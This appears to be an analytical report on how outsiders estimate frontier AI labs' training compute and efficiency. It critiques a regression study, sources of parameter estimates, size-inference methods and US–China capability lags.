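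Model size seems to explain that result. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on only the 61 largest models from major developers, where the slope falls to 0.467. In that sample OpenAI is 3.3 times as efficient as Microsoft. Its lead over DeepSeek is about the same as before, at 4.2×, but its lead over Meta grows from 2.2× to 31×. The estimate of shared progress is 7.5× for the full sample, 2.2× for all 122 models from major developers, and 51× for the 61 largest. These splits leave few models per developer, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they show that the choice of sample can reverse a ranking of labs.

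Distillation distorts the comparison further, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's efficiency. Nvidia has the highest developer effect in the study, at 61×. Its Minitron 4B is also the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% after a correction for guessing. The study puts Minitron's training compute at 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of what the first model to pass that score needed. That is only enough to train a four-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting parts out of a larger model and distilling the result, so the compute estimate seems to leave out the larger model's training.

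Models from the same developer vary widely in efficiency. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Some of that spread must be error in the compute figures, but if even a tenth of it is real, measuring one OpenAI model tells an analyst little about OpenAI's efficiency as a whole.

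### How much compute explains at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues' main finding is that training compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They reached it by breaking down the rise in score from the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After the correction for guessing, Llama 2 scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, which contributes 3.7 × 0.789 ≈ 2.9 in their regression. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3. These add up to more than the actual rise, so the breakdown subtracts 1.3 by treating GPT-4.5 as much less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 was for a Meta model.

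This result covers two years of growth, during which the top model's training compute rose 5,000-fold. It is weak evidence about the gap between two labs at the same moment. If OpenAI and Anthropic each train a model with 10^26 FLOP and one scores higher, the amount of compute can't be the reason.

The 10^27.6 is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) estimated that GPT-4.5 used slightly less compute than Grok 4. At 40% utilisation, 4 × 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than three years. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $5.6 billion, more than the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all its research and training compute in 2024.

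### Where the figure came from

Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 16 large closed models, including GPT-4.5, from one website, LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that the numbers are very uncertain, but say they knew of no other source. The site belongs to the analyst Alan D. Thompson (not the study's co-author Neil Thompson). Thompson (2026) says he bases his estimates on prices, benchmark scores, chip supply, comparisons with open-weight models, rumours and private conversations with labs. He says a model he estimates at 2 trillion parameters could have roughly 1 to 3 trillion.

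OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, and Thompson's *Models Table* lists 4.5 trillion. At 4.5 trillion parameters, training compute of 4 × 10^27 FLOP implies about 150 trillion training tokens, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

Thompson's token count also depends on his size estimate. He multiplies the parameter count by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts the result using other evidence. Without that adjustment, a parameter count that is twice too large makes the compute estimate four times too large. Some of his size ranges are wider than a factor of two. His *GPT-5* page, for example, gives about 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters.

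Mertens and colleagues may have made a bigger error in how they used the numbers. The formula for training compute uses active parameters, but the *Models Table* lists total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, and the study seems to have used the total. The study puts DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 685 billion total parameters and about 15 trillion tokens. Using the model's 37 billion active parameters instead gives 10^24.5 FLOP, about 18 times lower.

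The same substitution would account for GPT-4.5's figure. According to the GPT-4 leak, about 15% of that model's parameters were active for each token. If GPT-4.5 had the same share, its estimated compute would fall from 4 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the hardware estimate's range. Nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4.5's active share, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### How the error reaches the efficiency estimate

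Overestimating GPT-4.5's compute lowers its estimated efficiency by the same factor. The table shows how the frontier calculation changes with other values for GPT-4.5's compute, keeping the slope at 0.789.

| GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Basis | Scale's contribution, out of 2.5 | GPT-4.5's efficiency compared with the study's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | Mertens and colleagues | 2.9 | 1× |
| 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, as a ceiling | 2.2 | 8× |
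| 2.6 × 10^26 | Midpoint of the hardware estimate | 2.0 | 15× |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's benchmark estimate | 1.5 | 62× |

Scale still makes the largest contribution in every row, though its share falls to about 60% in the last one, so the broad conclusion holds. The finding that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model is less certain. More than half of that apparent inefficiency disappears with the Grok 4 ceiling, and all of it disappears with the benchmark estimate.

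The effect on OpenAI's multiplier depends on how many of its models have the same error. If OpenAI had four models in the data and only GPT-4.5's value was wrong, by a factor of eight, the company average would be too low by 8^(1/4), or about 1.7×. The multiplier would rise from 10× to about 18×. If all four values were wrong by that much, it would rise to about 80×. These figures are rough because correcting the data would also change the slope.

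### Estimating compute from the scores it should explain

Thompson estimates parameters and compute partly from jumps in benchmark scores, and the first benchmark he names is MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues then use his estimates to explain MMLU-Pro scores, so for these models their regression partly measures an assumption already built into its inputs.

Suppose a lab is G times as efficient as a typical developer and trained a model with C FLOP. An analyst who infers compute purely from the model's score, assuming typical efficiency, will estimate G × C. A regression on that estimate will show no advantage for the lab, however large G is. If the analyst gives the score a weight of w and independent evidence a weight of 1 − w (on a logarithmic scale), the compute estimate is C × G^w and the measured advantage is G^(1 − w). With a true gain of 5× and equal weights, the measured advantage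 would be about 2.2×. This bias attributes gains from better methods to scale, which is also the direction of the study's main finding.

In its guide, Epoch AI advises anyone studying the relationship between benchmarks and compute to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores, and its database has a field for filtering them out. It also avoided using benchmark scores to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and better methods would have made its compute look too high.

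Filtering Thompson's estimates is harder because his public table doesn't show how much weight he gave benchmark scores in each one. He also says he has private information from several labs, which could make some of the estimates much better than guesses from benchmarks, but outsiders can't check which ones.

### The check without the 16 models

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 793 models that don't depend on the website. They report that the main patterns held and that compute was still the dominant source of progress at the frontier. The best model in this sample is DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 to its lead over Llama 2 70B.

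The table for this check contains an error. Its four contributions add up to 1.2, but it lists a total of 2.5, the same as in the original comparison. The two scores imply a rise of 1.8. If that is right, compute explains about 80% of it, which agrees with the main result.

However, the check keeps a compute figure for DeepSeek V3 that fits its total parameters rather than its active ones. With active parameters, compute would contribute only about 0.5 out of 1.8, and better methods and data would have to explain most of the rest. Removing the website's guesses therefore doesn't show that scale drives the frontier. Overestimating DeepSeek's compute also makes it look less efficient than it is, so the 4.6× lead that the main regression implies for OpenAI over DeepSeek may be too large.

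The check helps little in estimating hidden gains because the 16 models it removes include most of the study's large closed models, and so most of the evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues also left out 10 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data do not cover the compute these models use while reasoning. With those models included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

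The omission matters more now than it did in early 2025 because reasoning methods brought a roughly 10× gain on some tests. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data. The saving helps explain why GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute.

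Extending the regression to these models would require figures for post-training compute, which labs rarely publish. This compute is harder to estimate from hardware than pre-training compute, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to generate answers. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for this work, so even if an analyst knew the exact number of chips and days, the compute estimate would still span a fourfold range.

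## Checking past estimates against later disclosures

Labs have not released the numbers needed to check most outside estimates of their efficiency. A few estimates can still be partly checked, because someone later measured the quantity or the lab published a related figure. Analysts can also test a method for estimating model size by applying it to open-weight models, whose true size is known.

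### The size of gpt-3.5-turbo

When OpenAI offered gpt-3.5-turbo through its API in 2023, the only published parameter count outsiders had to go by was GPT-3's 175 billion. Because the models had similar names, 175 billion was the obvious guess for gpt-3.5-turbo too. OpenAI has not published the real figure. The best check on that guess is the model's embedding width, which Finlayson and colleagues measured at about 4,096 in 2024.

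Their method also gave the correct width for open models whose width was known. OpenAI's API was harder to work with because it returned different probabilities for identical queries, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. The researchers told the copies apart by the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which stays the same when a user adjusts the scores of other tokens. This took up two of the five probabilities in each response. They estimated that getting each complete output from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 133,000 calls, compared with 25,000 if the API had always returned the same probabilities.

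GPT-3's width is 12,288, three times gpt-3.5-turbo's 4,096. Further training doesn't change a model's width, so gpt-3.5-turbo can't be GPT-3 with extra training. At a width of 4,096, a standard dense transformer would need about 870 layers to hold 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 96. If gpt-3.5-turbo has 32 layers and isn't a mixture-of-experts model, it has about 6.4 billion parameters, and the obvious guess of 175 billion was 27 times too high.

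The measurement refutes the reasoning behind the guess of 175 billion parameters, but the number could still be right if the model has a mixture-of-experts design. With eight full-size experts in each of 32 layers, the guess would be about five times too high, and with 40 it would be right by coincidence.

The measurement is more useful for estimating training compute, because the formula uses active parameters. If each token passes through two full-size experts per layer, a 32-layer model has about 11 billion active parameters, whether each layer has eight experts or forty. An analyst who put 175 billion into the formula would have overestimated the compute per training token by a factor of 16, or 27 if the model is dense. Any estimate of OpenAI's efficiency based on that figure would have been too low by the same factor. The number of layers is still a guess, and doubling it would halve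 both factors.

### Prices of models whose size is public

Prices are the most common basis for guesses about closed models. Meta's Llama models offer a direct test because many companies sell them and their parameter counts are public. MIRI fitted its line (a fixed $0.03 plus $0.02 per ten billion parameters) to the lowest prices in the market. The table inverts this line to show the sizes implied by the lowest, median and highest prices that MIRI found for two Llama models.

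| Model and price per million tokens | Implied size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, lowest ($0.20) | 85 billion | 1.2× too high |
| Llama 3.1 70B, median ($0.70) | 335 billion | 4.8× too high |
| Llama 3.1 70B, highest ($2.90) | 1.4 trillion | 20× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, lowest ($0.90) | 435 billion | 1.1× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, median ($3.50) | 1.7 trillion | 4.3× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, highest ($9.50) | 4.7 trillion | 12× too high |

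The lowest prices do well partly because MIRI used prices like these to fit the line. The median rows are a better guide to what happens when an analyst has only one seller's price, as with a closed model. Even a single seller's prices are noisy. Amazon charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, though the two models are the same size.

Mixture-of-experts models add another source of error. One seller offered an 8-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 for $0.25, which implies a dense model of 110 billion parameters, three times DeepSeek-V3's active parameter count and about a sixth of its total. The cheapest price for Mixtral 8x22B, $0.60, implies 285 billion parameters, but its eight experts of 22 billion parameters can total at most 176 billion.

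MIRI also tried the method on GPT-4, using the rumoured design instead of a disclosed one. It estimated that this design should cost about as much to serve as a dense model of 950 billion parameters. GPT-4's launch price was $37.50 per million tokens, which on the line above implies almost 19 trillion parameters. OpenAI was charging 18 times its cost if that line is used to estimate the cost. The markup was about 2× when measured against Microsoft Azure's prices and 4.5× against Together AI's. MIRI's analyst settled on somewhere between 1× and 10×. All three figures assume that serving costs had not changed since early 2023, which the analyst called "very dubious". If costs had fallen since then, the real markup at launch was smaller.

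### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, and OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training compute. The closest available check is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that did about as well on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10^25, a figure it calls a "speculative guesstimate". On those figures, R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute.

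The two numbers are based on very different evidence. DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts of the model it built R1 on, and the formula gives about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for that model's pre-training. The o1 figure is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training, so it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. That estimate comes from benchmark scores and could be off by a factor of up to five.

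An estimate from price and speed points to a much smaller gap. Erdil's figure for GPT-4o was about 200 billion total parameters. If 15% of them are active, as in the leaked design of GPT-4, each token uses 30 billion. Training on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, would take

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is only 1.5 times R1's total. To reach 4 × 10^25 with 30 billion active parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 220 trillion tokens. So at least one of the outside estimates for GPT-4o is probably wrong, or OpenAI activated a much larger share of GPT-4o's parameters per token than it reportedly did with GPT-4. Until someone settles this, DeepSeek's efficiency advantage could be 10× or close to nothing.

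R1 shows that about 4 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to get near o1's scores on some benchmarks, and outsiders didn't have to guess the model's size. But R1 can't show how OpenAI trained o1, or whether OpenAI used more compute than it needed. The comparison also doesn't point to a hidden efficiency gain at OpenAI, since DeepSeek appears more efficient. However, DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which is usually easier than leading, and Epoch AI warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

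### The size of GPT-5's training run

Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the simplest way to forecast its training compute was to extend the trend from earlier GPT models. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published later that year in the newsletter Transformer, each generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

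The midpoint of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast was at least four times too high if Epoch AI is right. If GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, as another Epoch AI comparison suggested, it took about 10^26 FLOP and the forecast was ten times too high.

A count of OpenAI's chips would have cast doubt on the forecast. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would take around 800,000 H100s over the same period, more than OpenAI had. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 H100s, and probably more. Josh You thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up about half of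 the chips for three months when OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

A hundredfold increase every two years would also require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You called unrealistic. Even a hundredfold increase every three years would require about fivefold growth a year.

OpenAI has not confirmed Epoch AI's conclusion, but in November 2026 it released relevant pre-training results for a series of its models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, presented the results and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The metric is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in next-token prediction. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). On OpenAI's main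 test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that they gave the right token a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and e^(−0.91), or 40%, respectively.

The scores hardly moved for almost three years after GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He thinks GPT-4.5 was the exception because it was larger, and that it scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

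That fits Epoch AI's conclusion. Better methods lower the loss at a given amount of compute, so if OpenAI's methods did not get worse after GPT-4.5, a later base model with a higher loss probably had less pre-training compute. The chart doesn't show how much less, because it plots the scores by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP, which would let outsiders fit OpenAI's loss curve and calculate how much compute each change of method had saved.

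The scores warrant caution for several reasons. OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code would score better even if it had not improved at anything else. OpenAI also concedes that the test set is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Zvi doubts that it is.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons of loss across the switch. Suppose GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token on a 1,000-token passage, a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have an average loss of 910 / 950 ≈ 0.96 and look worse. OpenAI may have corrected for this. If it didn't, the chart may understate progress after GPT-4. The change shouldn't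 affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, because both came after it.

The same disclosure allows a check on a second forecast. Transformer reported that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which would resume the old trend. Nvidia's remark about 100,000 chips implies that GPT-6 Astra used between 3.6 × 10^26 and 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, and that whole range is above the GPT-4.5 midpoint. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The forecast was probably right, though the acceleration alone doesn't prove it, since better methods would also lower the loss. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common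 AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, but doesn't give the share of each.

Microsoft then made the first direct comparison with another lab. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman suggested that other labs might report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, so that labs with different tokenizers could compare scores. Shared scores would replace one unreliable input to efficiency estimates, benchmark results, which labs can train towards. An analyst would still need the training compute of both models to determine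 which lab is more efficient.

### How long a secret lasts

A hidden gain can become known without any disclosure if rivals find the method themselves. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, several labs had reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less compute.

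Epoch AI's writer compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab shows that something is possible, others put in effort they would not have risked before. That suggests secrets behind visible achievements last the shortest time. A cleverly filtered training set produces no new kind of product for rivals to chase, so a gain from data could stay hidden for much longer. Both examples are also cases where outsiders succeeded in reproducing the method. If nobody has reproduced a lab's method, outsiders may not know it exists, and it can't appear in a list of reproduction times.

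Even a rival that learned the method on the day of release would have to train a model, which might take three months. Epoch AI's writer also doubts that copying saves the followers much money. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a lot for themselves. Large labs also learn from small ones, especially when the small labs publish.

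The lifetime of a secret can be turned into a rough size for the hidden gain. Suppose a lab's methods improve by a factor r each year, and each improvement stays secret for T years before everyone has it. Then

hidden gain = r^T

If efficiency improves 3× a year and each improvement stays exclusive to the lab for seven months, the hidden gain is 3^(7/12), or about 1.9×. At 10× a year, it is 3.8×. The three months of training time alone would give 1.3× at 3× a year. These figures assume that every improvement becomes widely known on the same schedule and that rivals discover nothing the lab lacks.

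In a talk published on 13 November 2026, Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said he expects secrecy to become a weaker defence, according to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, a summary of a Japanese news article. The article explains that as AI automates research, a company can work out a rival's technology without stealing it. It adds that AI systems have already reached unpublished scientific findings independently.

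Some evidence supports the premise that AI now contributes to AI research. OpenAI says its latest models had meaningful design input from AI, although it credits automation with only part of the 2026 gains. Pachocki says simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and thinks AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of pre-training advances as soon as 2027. If the ideas are simple, several labs' systems might well find the same ones. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3× to 3×. METR thought AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow it down.

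But faster research also produces secrets faster. If AI doubles the pace of a lab's discoveries, r rises from 3 to 9. If it also halves the lifetime of each secret, to three and a half months, the hidden gain is 9^(3.5/12), which is 1.9× again. Achiam's prediction would be right about each secret, but the lab's total advantage would not have changed. The gain would shrink to 1.4× if only the lifetime halved, and grow to 3.6× if only the pace doubled.

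The outcome depends largely on whether rivals have research systems as good as the leader's. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research than competitors can. They can also withhold their strongest models for a while. A follower using an earlier public model might rediscover a leader's older methods quickly and its newer ones slowly. Achiam's argument is therefore stronger for two leading labs with similar models than for a leading lab and a small open-weight developer.

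### The methods compared

Most of the errors in the table below come from tests on open-weight models. Errors for closed models are probably larger, because those models are often bigger than any in the tests and their makers choose prices, speeds and refusals for their own reasons. The table gives no typical error for leaks because OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check the best-known ones.

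| Method | Hits | Misses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width from full output probabilities | Found the width of open models; showed that gpt-3.5-turbo is not a retrained GPT-3 | Can't detect the number of layers or experts | Very small for width; 5× or more for total size |
| Width and timing from restricted APIs | Exact width for 4 of 32 open models | Width up to 64% off; no test above 30 billion parameters | 23% for width; 53–65% for size above 3 billion parameters |
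| Price | Within 1.2× for two Llama models at the lowest price | 12× to 20× too high at the highest price | 4× to 5× at the median price |
| Speed | Sizes of two PaLM models within 36% | DeepSeek-V3 looks smaller than Llama 3 70B | Under 1.5× for similar dense models; about 10× for mixture-of-experts models |
| Rare facts | 72% of open models within 2× | V4-Pro about 10× too small with reasoning off; first estimate for GPT-5.5 later halved | 2× to 3×, more if the model refuses often |
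| Memorised text | Lower bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models | One bound was only 11% of the true size | Within 2× for dense models |
| Training compute from benchmark scores | Usually the right order of magnitude | DeepSeek-V2 4.6× too high | 2.2× |
| Extending the trend in training compute | GPT-6 probably larger than GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 about 4× to 10× too high | Too few cases |
| Leaks | GPT-4's reported size fits the other evidence | Its reported token count has a single source | Unknown |

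## Putting a range on a lead in effective compute

To compare two labs or two countries, an analyst has to combine an estimate of how much compute each side has with an estimate of how efficiently each side uses it. Both estimates can be wrong by large factors, and the range on the combined result is wider than the range on either one.

### Combining the errors

The lead in effective compute is a product:

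L = R × E

where R is one side's computing divided by the other's and E is the same ratio for efficiency. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log L = log R + log E. If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the typical errors) add up. For ranges that cover the same probability, this gives

w_L = √(w_R² + w_E²)

where w is the logarithm of the factor by which an estimate could be off in either direction. The formula assumes that errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

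Suppose, for illustration, that side A has ten times as much compute as side B, give or take a factor of 2, and an analyst's best guess is that the two are equally efficient, give or take a factor of 5.

| Ratio of A to B (illustrative) | Best estimate | 80% range | w | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10× | 5× to 20× | 0.30 | 16% |
| Efficiency | 1× | 0.2× to 5× | 0.70 | 84% |
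| Effective compute | 10× | 1.7× to 58× | 0.76 | 100% |

Multiplying the ends of the two ranges would give 1× to 100×. That is too wide for an 80% range, because the true value would reach either end only if both estimates were far off in the same direction. These inputs give about a 5% chance that B is ahead.

Reducing the efficiency error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2 would narrow the range to between 3.8× and 27×. Better information about chips would hardly narrow it, because an analyst who knew R exactly would still get a range of 2× to 50×.

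### Shared errors

The two errors are often correlated. If the analyst infers efficiency from benchmark scores, an overestimate of A's compute lowers the estimate of A's efficiency by the same factor, so the error cancels out of L. Adding the variances as if independent then counts it twice. In the example, if the factor of 5 already includes the factor of 2 from the compute estimate, the correct range for the lead is 2.3× to 43×. The compute estimate then affects only how much of the lead is attributed to hardware and how much to methods.

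Mistakes also cancel when they change both labs' figures by the same factor. If an analyst assumes that both labs' models use 3% of their parameters for each token when both use 6%, the two compute figures will be wrong but their ratio will still be right.

Other errors reinforce each other. Someone who overrates a lab's engineers will probably overestimate both how busy it keeps its chips and how good its methods are. If the correlation between these two errors is 0.5, the 80% range in the example widens to 1.3× to 77×.

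Averaging several estimates helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Two independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 5, have an average accurate to within a factor of about 3. If both rely on the same guess about a closed model's compute, averaging does not reduce the error from that guess, and neither does adding more estimates that rely on it.

### From a multiplier to months

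A lead is easier to picture as time. If progress multiplies effective compute by G each year, then

months = 12 × log L / log G

If we count only gains from better methods, a 5× lead in effective compute is about 8 months of progress at 10× a year and about 18 months at 3×. The same multiplier is a shorter lead when progress is faster, so uncertainty about the yearly rate makes the length of the lead uncertain too.

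For the whole lead, G should usually include growth in compute as well as improvements in methods. With frontier training compute growing 4.2× a year and methods improving 3× a year, G is 12.6, and the illustrative 10× lead is about 11 months, with a range of roughly 3 to 19. If methods improve 10× a year instead, the lead is about 7 months, with a range of 2 to 13. A follower who can't buy more chips and improves its methods 3× a year would need about 25 months to close the gap.

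### The tenfold gap between American and Chinese labs

The illustrative 10× is close to a real figure. In its April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was larger. These totals include experiments and serving users, so they don't show that any American training run was ten times the size of a Chinese one. The comparison also leaves out Alibaba and other large Chinese companies.

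Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference with efficiency. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distil their models. Each narrows the gap only if it benefits that lab more than the leaders, because equal gains would leave the gap at tenfold.

Of the three, only invention could put the poorer lab ahead of the leader. There is some reason to expect invention from labs that are short of chips. DeepSeek devised a compressed cache and a widely used reinforcement learning method, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some innovations, like the transformer, help more in larger runs. The richer labs also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek,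 even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks the rich labs probably innovate faster, noting that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Other labs can copy a leader's methods quickly, but the leader can copy theirs too. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. This is only weak evidence, because market value isn't compute, but it doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold gap.

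### What distillation saves

Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, the resulting models reached a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with several times less pre-training compute than usual. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they needed several orders of magnitude less.

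The 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8% on MATH, against R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on the science questions, against R1's 71.5%. The much larger gap on the science questions suggests that the saving depends on how narrow the skill is.

There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Other parts of its training recipe must have contributed, so distillation saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the minis do noticeably worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold,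 but probably not tenfold.

Distillation also needs little data. The R1 experiment used about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from the alleged exchanges. That is 0.3% of the number DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has done this. One technique is to look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often and trace them to other models. DeepSeek seems, from this evidence, to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek, and isn't sure how much weight this kind of evidence deserves.

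Because compute figures usually leave out the teacher model's training, distillation makes a lab's own methods look better than they are. If a Chinese model matches an American one with a fifth of the training compute, an analyst who ignores distillation will credit the Chinese lab with methods that are 5× better. If distillation cut the compute needed by 4×, the lab's own methods are only 1.25× better.

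The same mistake can hide an American lab's efficiency gains. If the open-weight models in the analyst's baseline gained 4× in efficiency from distilling American models, a closed lab with a true hidden gain of 4× will appear to have none.

In the illustrative example, a 4× saving for side B would cut A's lead to 2.5×, with a range of 0.4× to 14×. The part of that range below 1× is misleading, because a lab that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. It would also need to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to match the teacher's reasoning on many kinds of tasks.

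### The measured lag

These estimates can be compared with how far Chinese models have lagged behind American ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and Epoch AI has published the scores and release dates of models released up to December 2025. For each of four strong Chinese models, all open-weight, the table lists the first American model that scored at least as high.

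| Chinese model | Score | First American model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 (125.8) | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 (132.3) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 (142.3) | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 (146.8) | 3 months |

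These lags understate how far behind the followers usually are, because each is measured on the day a Chinese lab released a strong model, and the gap grows between releases. By mid-December 2025, no Chinese or open-weight model in the table had matched o3, which was then eight months old. The scores are also uncertain. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score has a range of 142.0 to 147.8, so its lag could be anywhere from six weeks to seven months.

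At a G of 12.6, a lag of three months corresponds to a lead of about 2× in effective compute, and a lag of eight months to about 5×. At a G of 42 (methods improving 10× a year), the leads are about 3× and 12×. All four leads fall within the illustrative range of 1.7× to 58×, mostly below its centre. If the gap in training compute is tenfold, Chinese labs have made up between nothing and a factor of 5 through efficiency.

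That is about what distillation would provide, but a smaller gap in training compute would look the same, and so would Chinese models trained more heavily towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI's weak guess is that the gap in capability has stayed about the same because the gap in overall compute has too. It describes the lag of open-weight models as "constant-ish". Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

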